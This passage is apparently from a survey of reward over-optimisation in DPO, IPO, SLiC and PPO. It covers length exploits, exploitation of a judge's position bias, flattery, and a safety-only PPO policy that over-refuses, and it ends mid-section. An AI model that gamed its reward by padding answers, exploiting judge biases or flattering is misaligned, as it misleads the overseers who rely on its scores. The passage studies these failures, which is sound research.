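The researchers first fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. They ran each combination of loss and model size at seven settings of the KL weight $\beta$, for 63 configurations in total, with one pass through the data per run. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

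For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. At the looser KL settings, the policy usually performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as its divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at the batch size used, and the learning rate only reached its full value after 150 updates.

With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a gap between two neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence of a real difference. The overall pattern is more convincing because it recurs across losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also found it when they trained a different model, Gemma 2 2B, with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their curves show that training on fixed pairs over-optimises, but they had no on-policy arm, so we can't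 tell from their results whether it does so more or less than the alternatives.

IPO held up better than the other two and moved less far from the reference at the same $\beta$. This fits the IPO paper's criticism of DPO, that a loss which always rewards a larger margin does not really enforce the KL constraint. Suppose a pair appears once and training brings its margin to 3. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy has then multiplied the odds between the two answers by $e^{30}$, based on one rater's choice. IPO's target margin of 1 limits this factor to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is still enormous.

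Model size also affected over-optimisation. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than the larger ones and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger policy made little difference against a frozen reward, while a larger reward model helped. The two findings are compatible because in DPO the policy and the reward model are the same network, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

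#### The same curve as a frozen reward?

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 scaling law for reinforcement learning to their results, using the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold score. The law's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. They found this somewhat surprising because the law came from policies trained against a separate reward model.

The fit doesn't establish that DPO fails for the same reason as PPO. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about as well, and Gao and colleagues had used that form for best-of-$n$ sampling, which doesn't train the policy. Any process that first improves the answers and then spoils them would probably fit one of these curves. The result does show that the decline is smooth and depends on distance from the reference, which is useful to a developer choosing a KL weight.

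#### Training statistics that miss the decline

Ordinary training statistics, such as accuracy and loss, were poor guides to the decline. Accuracy measures how often the policy's implicit reward ranks a held-out pair the way the rater did. For DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. Loss predicted the win rate no better than accuracy did.

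High ranking accuracy does not guarantee a high win rate, because accuracy is measured on pairs that somebody else wrote, while the win rate is measured on answers the policy itself produces. A policy can rank every pair in the test set correctly and still put most of its probability on answers that resemble neither member of any pair.

Falling probabilities are another ambiguous signal. DPO pushes the preferred answer up relative to the rejected one, but in practice the probabilities of both often fall. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this is partly arithmetic. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble samples from it. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately

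$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

which is never positive. Any move away from the reference lowers it, including a good one. When the researchers plotted the win rate against this quantity, it again rose and then fell. Some loss of probability on the dataset's answers therefore accompanies improvement, since a policy that writes better summaries than the dataset's has to write different ones. But the loss and the training data do not determine which different ones it will write.

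### Length as a learned shortcut

Length is the easiest exploit to measure. DPO amplifies the raters' preference for longer answers, and earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues cite found that a model's answers keep getting longer during DPO training even after its win rate stops improving.

A small example shows how this can happen without any sampling. Suppose a prompt has a 100-word answer, a 200-word answer and a padded 300-word answer. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The raters compare only the first two and prefer the 200-word answer 73% of the time, because it is better. The policy has one adjustable parameter, which raises or lowers an answer's log-probability in proportion to its length.

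DPO fits the comparison exactly by setting the parameter so that every 100 extra words multiply an answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL weight. The padded answer is 100 words longer than the preferred one, so its odds are multiplied by that factor a second time. Its probability rises from 2% to 7.5% at a KL weight of 1, and to 99.9% at a weight of 0.1. No rater saw the padded answer, and a developer who inspected the dataset would have found nothing wrong.

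A real language model has billions of parameters and can learn much more than length, but it may still rely on length. To measure how much, Rafailov and colleagues sampled answers from each trained model and tested how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. Length explained far more of the reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when the KL constraint was tight. The researchers hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to its reference model, learns the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

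If that is right, staying close to the reference model protects less against reward hacking than it appears to. A tight KL constraint limits how much the policy changes, but a disproportionate share of the change it allows may go into shortcuts. This remains a hypothesis, because the evidence is correlational and covers only one summarisation dataset.

A length penalty does not solve the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added one to DPO training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its length-corrected win rates improved, but the curve still rose and then fell, so the policy must also have been getting worse in some way other than length. At some KL settings the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one, and they suspect that the penalty may even aggravate over-optimisation.

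### Why finite pairs leave the loss undecided

The length example depended on a policy with one parameter, but the earlier example with answers A, B and C did not. In that earlier example, the DPO loss put no limit on the probability of C, which appeared in none of the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues explain why.

For a given prompt, training changes the log-probability of each possible answer $y$ by $\delta(y)=\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. A preference pair enters the loss only through the difference between $\delta$ for the preferred answer and $\delta$ for the rejected one. If $\delta$ is written as a vector with one entry per possible answer, this difference is $q^\top\delta$, where $q$ is a vector with $+1$ for the preferred answer, $-1$ for the rejected one and zeros everywhere else.

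Their example has three answers and two raters who contradict each other. One prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. Nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything. The DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m),\qquad m=\beta\,(\delta(y_1)-\delta(y_2))$$

The loss reaches its minimum of $2\log 2$, about 1.39, at $m=0$, which requires only that the policy keep the reference policy's odds between $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the reference gave both the same probability, every policy of the form $(p,\,p,\,1-2p)$ is optimal, however much probability it gives the unseen answer $y_3$. Rafailov and colleagues also list the policy that always gives $y_3$ as optimal, although the loss is undefined there and training could only approach it.

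Stacking the vectors $q$ for all pairs gives a matrix $Q$, which here is

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Any change $u$ in the null space of $Q$, meaning $Qu=0$, leaves the loss unchanged. One such change lowers $\delta(y_1)$ and $\delta(y_2)$ by the same amount. The probabilities then no longer sum to one, but raising $\delta(y_3)$ corrects this without changing the loss, because the third column of $Q$ contains only zeros.

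Disagreement between the raters is not essential, but it gives the DPO loss a minimum at a finite margin. With a single pair that the raters agreed on, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew.

This freedom is vast in a language model. The 92,000 comparisons in the summarisation experiment impose at most 92,000 constraints, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of only ten tokens.

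A separate reward model trained on the same pairs has the same gap, and its score for $y_3$ is equally arbitrary. But in RLHF, a wrong score does harm only once the policy produces the answer and training reinforces it. DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so if it overrates $y_3$, the policy is already too likely to produce it. DPO doesn't search for overrated answers, but it also has no later stage at which someone could notice the wrong score before it affects what the model writes.

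#### A test on a small tree

Training may not find the bad policies that minimise the loss. It starts at the reference policy and moves in small steps, so it might settle on a harmless solution. Nobody can add up the probability of every unseen answer in a full-sized model, so Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a toy problem where they could.

The policy, a small recurrent network, makes three choices in a row, each among three options, so it can produce 27 sequences. The researchers first trained it to imitate three of those sequences. They then trained it on one preference between two of those three, using each of DPO, IPO and SLiC at KL weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

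All three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, often onto just a few. With IPO and SLiC, the probability of both sequences in the preference pair could fall a long way, even the preferred one. DPO's results varied between runs, as one would expect of a loss with many equally good solutions, and in some runs it kept much of its probability on the preferred sequence. Changing the KL weight did not alter the overall trend.

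The researchers deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data by using only one preference among 27 sequences. The experiment shows that gradient training can drift into the null space, but not how far a large pretrained model would drift. Pretraining probably helps, because a fluent model's unseen answers are mostly sensible text. IPO performed best on the summaries but no better than the others on the tree, which is another reason not to read too much into the toy experiment.

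Rafailov and colleagues also speculate about why a loose KL constraint makes over-optimisation worse. According to earlier theory, a language model's scores for possible next tokens can be interpreted as estimates of future reward. The value of a half-written answer then depends on a sum over every token that could come next, including tokens that no training example contains. When $\beta$ is small, the largest term dominates this sum, so one overrated token can inflate the value of every partial answer that leads to it. On this account, DPO does use a reward on unseen text, although only implicitly. They did not test this explanation directly.

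### Bad luck in small samples

Training can also misjudge an answer that the data covers, if that answer appears in only one or two comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse answer sometimes wins by chance. These errors average out over many comparisons, but most preference datasets include each answer in very few, often just one.

Theorists distinguish two types of reward hacking that result from this. In Type I, a poor answer looks good because it won comparisons by luck, and training makes the policy give it often. In Type II, a good answer that the policy already gave often looks poor because it lost comparisons by luck, and training makes the policy give it less often.

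Suppose a prompt has a good, a fair and a poor answer, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −2. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, for an average true reward of 0.30. The dataset contains one comparison, either between the poor and fair answers, where the poor one wins 12% of the time, or between the fair and good answers, where the fair one wins 27% of the time. Suppose the worse answer wins, and DPO trains on that result with a KL weight of 1 until the margin reaches 3. Each answer has its own logit, so training doesn't change the logit of the third answer.

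| Comparison in the data | Good | Fair | Poor | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.30 |
| Poor beats fair (Type I) | 48.2% | 8.6% | 43.2% | −0.38 |
| Fair beats good (Type II) | 5.6% | 89.4% | 5.0% | −0.04 |

Both accidents leave the policy worse than it was, even though the raters were unbiased and labelled honestly. Inspecting the data would not reliably help, because one surprising choice looks much like another. On-policy training with fresh labels would have a good chance of correcting the Type I case, since an answer with a probability of 43% soon comes up for comparison again. The Type II case is harder to correct this way, because the policy seldom samples an answer that has become rare.

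The two failures need different remedies. Pessimism treats answers with little data as if they were bad. This guards against Type I, because one lucky win is not enough to promote the poor answer. In Type II, the good answer also has little data, so pessimism does not help it.

A method called POWER-DL therefore has two parts. POWER deals with Type I by optimising against a cautious estimate of the reward, combined with a weighted entropy term. The other part, dynamic labels (DL), deals with Type II by letting the labels themselves change during training. If a label is a number $\ell$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the first answer is better, then the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is

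$$\sigma(m)-\ell$$

The label starts at the recorded choice and moves towards the policy's current estimate, $\sigma(m)$. As the two approach each other, the gradient shrinks until the pair no longer changes the policy. Suppose the policy regards two answers as equally good and the data records a loss for the first. The gradient starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 once the label has moved from 0 to 0.4. The aim is for pairs with little support to lose their influence in this way, while comparisons that recur with the same result change the policy before their labels have moved far.

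The drawback is that a rare comparison may be correct. If the reference policy has a dangerous behaviour and only a handful of pairs penalise it, a method that discounts thinly supported pairs may discount those too. Dynamic labels protect what the reference policy already does, which is desirable to the extent that the policy is good.

### Reward hacking or overfitting

Dai and colleagues call DPO's decline overfitting. Rafailov and colleagues call it over-optimisation and concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for methods like DPO. They see overfitting in supervised learning and reward hacking in reinforcement learning as forms of over-optimisation.

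In the summarisation runs, summary quality began to decline within the first pass through the preference data, and held-out accuracy was almost unrelated to that quality. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this very well, because it usually comes from seeing the same examples repeatedly and lowers held-out accuracy. The policies went wrong mainly in the text they generated, which the loss does not directly constrain.

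By the definition used so far, reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. DPO's proxy is the implicit reward, and its average over the policy's own answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

So whenever the KL divergence grew while the win rate fell, the policy's implicit reward for its own answers was rising as their quality declined. That fits the definition, but the definition is too easy to meet here, because the implicit reward changes with the policy and isn't an independent score that the policy has learned to exploit. Its average would rise in the same way if the policy moved towards excellent answers.

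Reinforcement learning and DPO also arrive at bad answers differently. Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward selects the answers that the reward overrates most. DPO drifts towards unseen answers without scoring them, so if the drift were random, it should find the worst exploits less often. The length results suggest that the drift is only partly random, because the policy extends whatever pattern separates the winners from the losers in its data. DPO is therefore probably less likely than PPO to find a subtle exploit unrelated to any pattern in its preference pairs, but no less likely to exaggerate a common bias.

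Misspecification is another possible source of error, which neither word covers. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when its assumptions exclude the truth. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the two terms in DPO's loss as implicit rewards that the model learns during training. The policy in the length example is misspecified because it can learn that longer is better or that shorter is better, but never that 200 words is best. Training it on ten thousand more comparisons of the first two answers would only reinforce the wrong rule.

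Whether researchers call the decline overfitting or reward hacking affects how they respond to it. If they see overfitting, they will collect more pairs of the same kind, train for less time and monitor held-out accuracy. More pairs reduce errors from chance, and stopping early limits the drift, but held-out accuracy did not reveal the decline, and more comparisons among familiar answers leave the unfamiliar ones unconstrained. Researchers who see reward hacking will look at what the policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues saw the decline only because they sampled summaries during training and had GPT-4 judge them, so they needed on-policy samples to tell when to stop, even though the method trains without them.

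## 2024: experiments that compare fixed and on-policy data

Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs did not include on-policy training, but several other groups compared fixed and on-policy data in 2024. On-policy training usually produced better answers, even when its reward was learned from the same fixed pairs. But most of these experiments measured average quality, so they are only indirect evidence about safety against reward hacking.

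### The same loss with different answers

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most tightly controlled comparison. Like Gao and colleagues in 2022, they used a large model in place of human raters. For each of four public datasets, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model on the human choices and used it to relabel the pairs. The datasets were OpenAI's summarisation dataset, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

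The policies had 770 million parameters. They first learned to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers from all four datasets, so they started close to the data. The offline arm then trained on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. The online arm fitted a proxy preference model of the same size to those pairs. At each step, it drew two answers from the current policy, used the proxy to pick the winner, and applied the same IPO loss. In the notation used for DPO above, this loss is $(m-\tfrac12)^2$. At the default KL weight of 0.1, it reaches zero when the policy's odds of the winner against the loser are $e^5$, or about 148, times the reference policy's odds.

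Two features of the design favoured fixed data. The gold model labelled the offline pairs, while the online arm used an imperfect copy of it. Tang and colleagues also pooled offline results from many learning rates, KL weights and training lengths, but used one group of settings throughout for the online arm.

The gold model then compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline policy trained online directly against the gold model. In both arms, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The online policies generally did better at equal divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, by a large margin for summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one for harmlessness and Chat Arena.

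### Replaying the on-policy data

One possible explanation is that the online policy's training data covers a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run (4,000 batches of 32) and trained a new policy on them as a fixed dataset. With the pairs in their original order, training must reproduce the online run because the starting model, loss and data are the same. It did, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware.

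They then shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. It did little better than a policy trained on the ordinary fixed data, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped when the pairs were thoroughly mixed. Coverage therefore can't explain most of the gap between online and fixed-data training. The pairs seem to have helped mainly while the policy was still producing similar answers.

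The original dataset's answers might also have been too poor to learn from. To test this, the researchers generated both answers in each pair with the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate. The gold model then labeled the pairs. A policy trained on them from the usual starting point barely improved, although both the answers and the labels were better than those in the online run.

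A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has four answers, A to D, from worst to best. The reference policy produces them with probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, and each answer has its own logit. A strong policy writes C and D, and a perfect judge prefers D. Training on this pair with the IPO loss above raises D's logit by 2.5 and lowers C's by 2.5. D's probability rises to 1.2%, but the policy still produces A or B nearly 99% of the time. Training on a comparison of A with B, the answers the policy already writes, would instead raise B's probability from 9% to 93%. Another round of sampling would compare B with whatever else the policy had begun to write.

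Further tests fit this explanation. Pairing an answer from the starting policy with one from an online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairing answers from online policies at 800 and 4,000 steps. The original data was hard to improve on, presumably because the starting policy had learned to imitate it. Fixed data can therefore be close to on-policy at the start of training, but it becomes less so as the policy changes.

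How much the order of the data matters depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that raises the probability of the winner without pushing down the loser. With this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training. On Chat Arena, even the ordinary fixed data matched online training and did slightly better at large divergences. This suggests that stale pairs do harm partly by lowering the probability of answers that the policy no longer gives.

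The researchers tested larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, while keeping the proxy the same size. The gap between ordinary fixed data and online training narrowed only slowly as the policy grew. The gap between shuffled online data and online training closed faster on two of the three tasks, so coverage may matter more for large models.

### Ranking pairs and writing answers

Policies trained on fixed pairs learned to rank those pairs correctly 60 to 70% of the time. The online policies' accuracy stayed around or slightly below chance (50%), but they wrote better answers. Among the fixed-data policies, ranking accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate, as Rafailov and colleagues also found.

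Tang and colleagues attribute this to what each arm has to learn. With fixed pairs, a policy can widen the margin by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. The preferred answers in the dataset became less likely in every arm, by far the most in the offline one. In the online arm, the pairs change as soon as the policy makes progress on them. The policy never gets good at ranking any fixed set, but it keeps shifting probability towards answers that win. None of the policies ranked pairs of their own answers better than chance, so even the online ones were far from the theoretical optimum, which would rank them correctly.

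The proxy judged answers more accurately than any of the policies did. But its accuracy on the online policy's answers fell during training, as those answers moved away from the pairs it had learned from. Tang and colleagues think this partly explains why the online policies eventually got worse. On-policy sampling keeps the training pairs relevant to the current policy, but a frozen proxy labels those pairs less reliably as training continues.

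An appendix describes a case of reward hacking that the main results leave out. The proxy takes both answers as input, and its choice depended slightly on their order, even though the researchers had randomised the order while fitting it. Online training could "easily exploit" this bias, which led to unintended behaviour. The researchers fixed the problem by scoring every pair in both orders and comparing the two scores.

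Offline training never uses the proxy, so it could not have exploited this flaw. The published curves therefore compare fixed data with on-policy training after someone had found and fixed one exploit. A developer who missed the bias might have got a much worse result from the online method. However, the bias had remained after an attempt to remove it, and running the policy against the proxy exposed it.

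### DPO and PPO on a safety dataset

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* has more direct evidence about harmful answers. Its authors used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They counted the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They trained a Llama 2 7B model that had already been fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They then evaluated the results with models from the dataset's official codebase, none of which were used in training.

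| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
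| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset. DPO's poor first result seems largely due to a mismatch between the model and its data. The Alpaca model did not write answers like those in SafeRLHF, and fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. Removing pairs of two unsafe answers also helped, perhaps because training on them raises the probability of one unsafe answer relative to the other.

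After both repairs and the removal of pairs in which both answers were safe, DPO still gave unsafe answers 4.2% of the time, about eight times PPO's rate of 0.5%. It was also much less helpful than PPO. Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate but not its helpfulness. On this dataset, training on fresh answers scored by a frozen reward produced a safer model than training on fixed pairs did.

PPO also failed when the researchers removed the same two kinds of pair from its reward model's training data. The reward model learned only about safety, and refusing to answer is always safe, so the PPO policy often refused. Its safety rate was 94.9%, but its helpfulness fell to −8.04, far below that of any model in the table. A developer who checked only the safety rate might have missed the failure.

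#### A proof that DPO can reach PPO's exploits

The paper also proves that any policy that optimises a reward model fitted to the pairs, under the usual KL penalty, also minimises the DPO loss. So any exploit that PPO can learn is also a possible outcome of DPO. DPO has other solutions that PPO does not, and some of them give answers that the reference policy never gives, which the KL penalty rules out in PPO.

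In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO moved towards unseen answers, as in Rafailov and colleagues' toy problem. It raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated unseen answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from moving towards them. PPO has this advantage only if the penalty is strong enough, and it was too weak in the earlier three-answer example.

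#### How far the advantage extends

With GPT-4 as the judge on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, PPO's answer beat DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts, lost on 30, and tied on the rest. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

PPO also depended heavily on its settings. The researchers used large batches, normalised the reward signal, and let the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. On APPS, a set of programming problems, an untuned version of PPO cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, while the tuned version raised it to 44.4%. The reference policy moved and the researchers did not match the methods on KL divergence, so these results don't show which method does better at equal divergence.

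The programming results also include cases where on-policy training did not help. Supervised fine-tuning alone slightly beat PPO for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 30.0% against 29.4% on introductory problems, although PPO did better at 13 and 34 billion. Iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning at all three sizes, even though tests run on the code gave it nearly perfect labels. It trained mostly on the model's own programs, taking a correct solution from the dataset only when the model had failed to write one.

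### When fresh samples make no difference

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when on-policy sampling is worthwhile. They suspected that it depends on how often the reference policy already gives the best answers. If it gives them often, the policy needs to change little during training, and stale data should be enough. If it rarely does, the policy has to change a lot, and data from its starting point becomes less and less useful.

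They tested this on artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length. They fitted a reward model to preference pairs, trained a policy against it with PPO, and varied how many answers the policy generated before updating on them. When the policy generated more answers per round, some were out of date by the time training used them.

In the first task, shorter answers were always better, so the ideal answer was empty. Fresher samples led to shorter answers, and led to them sooner. In the second, the ideal was the dataset's average length of 203, and freshness hardly mattered. In the third, shorter was again better, but the researchers cut 95% of the preference data to much shorter lengths, so the dataset no longer resembled the policy's outputs. Freshness helped again, and the gaps in proxy score were larger than in the first task.

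The researchers found the same benefit with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, where a gold reward model judged the answers. They also combined on-policy samples with the DPO loss. This combination beat PPO and DPO on fixed pairs in the two tasks that rewarded short answers. In the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well.

These results suggest that fixed data is often adequate for small corrections to a model that mostly behaves well. On-policy training has a clear advantage for behaviour that the model rarely shows. But if the reward overrates something that the reference policy seldom writes, fresh samples should also help the policy find that exploit faster, just as they helped it find very short answers. Tajwar and colleagues could not observe much of this in the length tasks, because a reward model learns length easily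 and is left with few errors to exploit.

### Replacing the proxy with a language-model judge

Guo and colleagues compared fixed preference pairs with pairs newly labeled by a language-model judge. In human evaluations on several tasks, their online method beat both direct training on fixed data and standard RLHF. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the method works with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss, so experimenters can change the source of the pairs while keeping the loss the same.

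People evaluated the results, which avoided the risk that a gold model would resemble the proxy. But the judge used in training may have added information that the original pairs lacked. The advantage over fixed data may therefore come from both fresher answers and this extra information, and the advantage over standard RLHF may come mainly from the judge.

Guo and colleagues also found that they could steer the judge by changing its instructions. This could be useful for safety, because a developer who notices that a policy has started to flatter users can instruct the judge to penalise flattery, and the next batch of labels will reflect the change. With fixed data, someone would have to relabel the pairs, and the pairs might not contain the new kind of flattery. Changing the instructions helps only if the developer has noticed the problem and the judge can detect it.

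In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked the judge to give each answer a numerical score instead of choosing between two answers. The scores agreed with human judgements more often than the choices did. The team trained the policy to imitate its own answers, giving more weight to the better ones, and report that this beat Guo and colleagues' method and other online RLHF methods. All these methods sample from the current policy, so the result concerns how to use a judge and does not replicate the gap between on-policy and fixed data.

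### Comparisons from 2026

Zhang and colleagues found that iterative DPO beat ordinary DPO when both started from the same comparisons, which partially replicates the 2024 results. Other recent work uses on-policy sampling without comparing it to fixed data. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* compared two rewards for training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments: Haiku's own scores and a stronger model's. Both arms are on-policy, so the gap between their results reflects the quality of the reward.

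Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, argue that strong research agents, which search the web over many steps to answer difficult questions, do not need online reinforcement learning. In a trial of online training, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 33,000 recorded searches and then trained it with DPO on 21,000 fixed preference pairs.

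Their agent scored higher on three of six benchmarks than WebExplorer-8B, a model of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, and lower on the other three. It scored 51.5 to WebExplorer-8B's 47.6 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but 26.6 to 31.8 on a Chinese web-search test, where it still narrowly beat one 32-billion-parameter agent.

This comparison isn't controlled, because the agents differed in data as well as training method. DPO added only one to four points to each score, so most of the agent's ability came from supervised fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues also list results for other agents, which suggest that the value of online training varies widely. Reinforcement learning raised one 30-billion-parameter agent's score on the Chinese test from 28.3 to 44.1, but lowered a 9-billion-parameter agent's score from 15.7 to 15.1.

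OffSeeker's fixed pairs were also partly on-policy. The fine-tuned model generated several attempts at each question, a language model scored them, and the researchers paired the two best with the two worst. DPO therefore began with data from the model it was training, the arrangement that worked best for fixed data in Tang and colleagues' tests.

In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish training on a model's own answers from training on answers from other sources. They say that answers from other sources can teach a model behaviour it would not reliably produce itself, while training on its own answers can correct what it does. This helps explain why supervised fine-tuning on recorded searches could improve a small agent so much, because a policy that almost never completes a search successfully has few good attempts to reinforce.

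### Evidence about safety

The 2024 experiments are good evidence that on-policy training handles one kind of reward error better than training on fixed data does. In Tang and colleagues' design, as in the 2022 scaling-law study, the proxy can be wrong only where it fails to copy the gold model, either because it has too little data or because the policy has moved to unfamiliar answers. Neither study counts errors that the two models share.

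The gold model was trained on human choices, which tend to favour long and agreeable answers. If an online policy became wordier or more flattering than an offline one, the gold model might have given it a higher score. Some of the measured advantage of on-policy training may therefore be reward hacking that the experiment could not detect. The SafeRLHF results have a similar weakness because the models that scored safety came from the same project as the training data.

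Average win rates also hide rare harm. If one of Tang and colleagues' policies gave dangerous answers to 1% of the 2,048 evaluation prompts (about 20) and lost all of those comparisons, its win rate would fall by at most one percentage point, about the size of the sampling error. A harmlessness win rate has the same limitation, because it records which of two answers is less harmful, not whether either is acceptable. Of the controlled comparisons, only the SafeRLHF experiment reports how often answers were unsafe, and it does not report how bad the worst ones were.

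Most of the models were also small, even for 2024. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test state-of-the-art models and that this might affect their conclusions. A 770-million-parameter policy could exploit a preference for one position in a pair, but it could hardly write a subtly false argument that persuades a careful judge. A more capable policy might write such an argument, and on-policy training would then reinforce it each time it persuaded the judge.

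These experiments used the gold model to find where each curve peaks, information that a developer training a real model would not have. On-policy training has the higher peak, but its advantage in practice depends on stopping near that peak. None of the experiments measured where developers would have stopped each method using only the signals available to them, or how often the resulting models would have done something harmful.

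## 2023 to 2025: when theory says fixed data is enough

The 2024 experiments compared methods on particular datasets. Over the same period, theorists studied what a fixed dataset must contain to guarantee that training on it produces a good policy. Their results depend on coverage, meaning how well the data includes the responses the trained policy is likely to give, and on how training treats responses missing from the data.

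### Covering every answer or one good policy

Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the distribution that the dataset's answers come from. One can measure how well the data covers a policy $\pi$ with the coefficient

$$C(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

If $C(\pi)=2$, the policy gives no answer more than twice as often as the data does. If the policy ever gives an answer that isn't in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

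Global coverage means one finite bound on the coefficient holds for every possible policy. One such policy gives the rarest answer every time, so the bound must be at least one divided by that answer's probability. For the ten-token sequences counted earlier, that is at least $10^{47}$. Single-policy coverage is much weaker because it requires a low coefficient for only one good policy.

Suppose answers A, B and C make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the data, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. The policy that always gives A has a coefficient of 2, while the global bound is 100. A reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C at 1.5. Its mean squared error on the data is only 0.01 because C is rare. Training that only maximises the score will produce a policy that always gives C, for a true reward of 0.5.

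If the mean squared error on the data is $\varepsilon$, the model's estimate of a policy's average reward can be wrong by at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon}$. This bound is 0.14 for the policy that always gives A and 1 for the policy that always gives C. A pessimistic method subtracts the bound from each estimate before it compares policies. A's score becomes 0.86 and C's becomes 0.5, so the method chooses A.

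This works in general. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its lowered score, which is at least the lowered score of any good policy $\pi^*$. That score is at most $2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon}$ below the true reward of $\pi^*$. The guarantee holds however badly the reward model misjudges everything outside the data, so pessimism needs only single-policy coverage.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

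The most striking evidence for fixed data comes from simulated robots. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied algorithms that learn only from recordings of earlier behaviour. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, and trained about 16,000 agents.

One task, Hopper, is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The table gives scores under the true reward for ATAC, one of the pessimistic algorithms tested. On this scale, recordings of an expert Hopper policy average 108.5.

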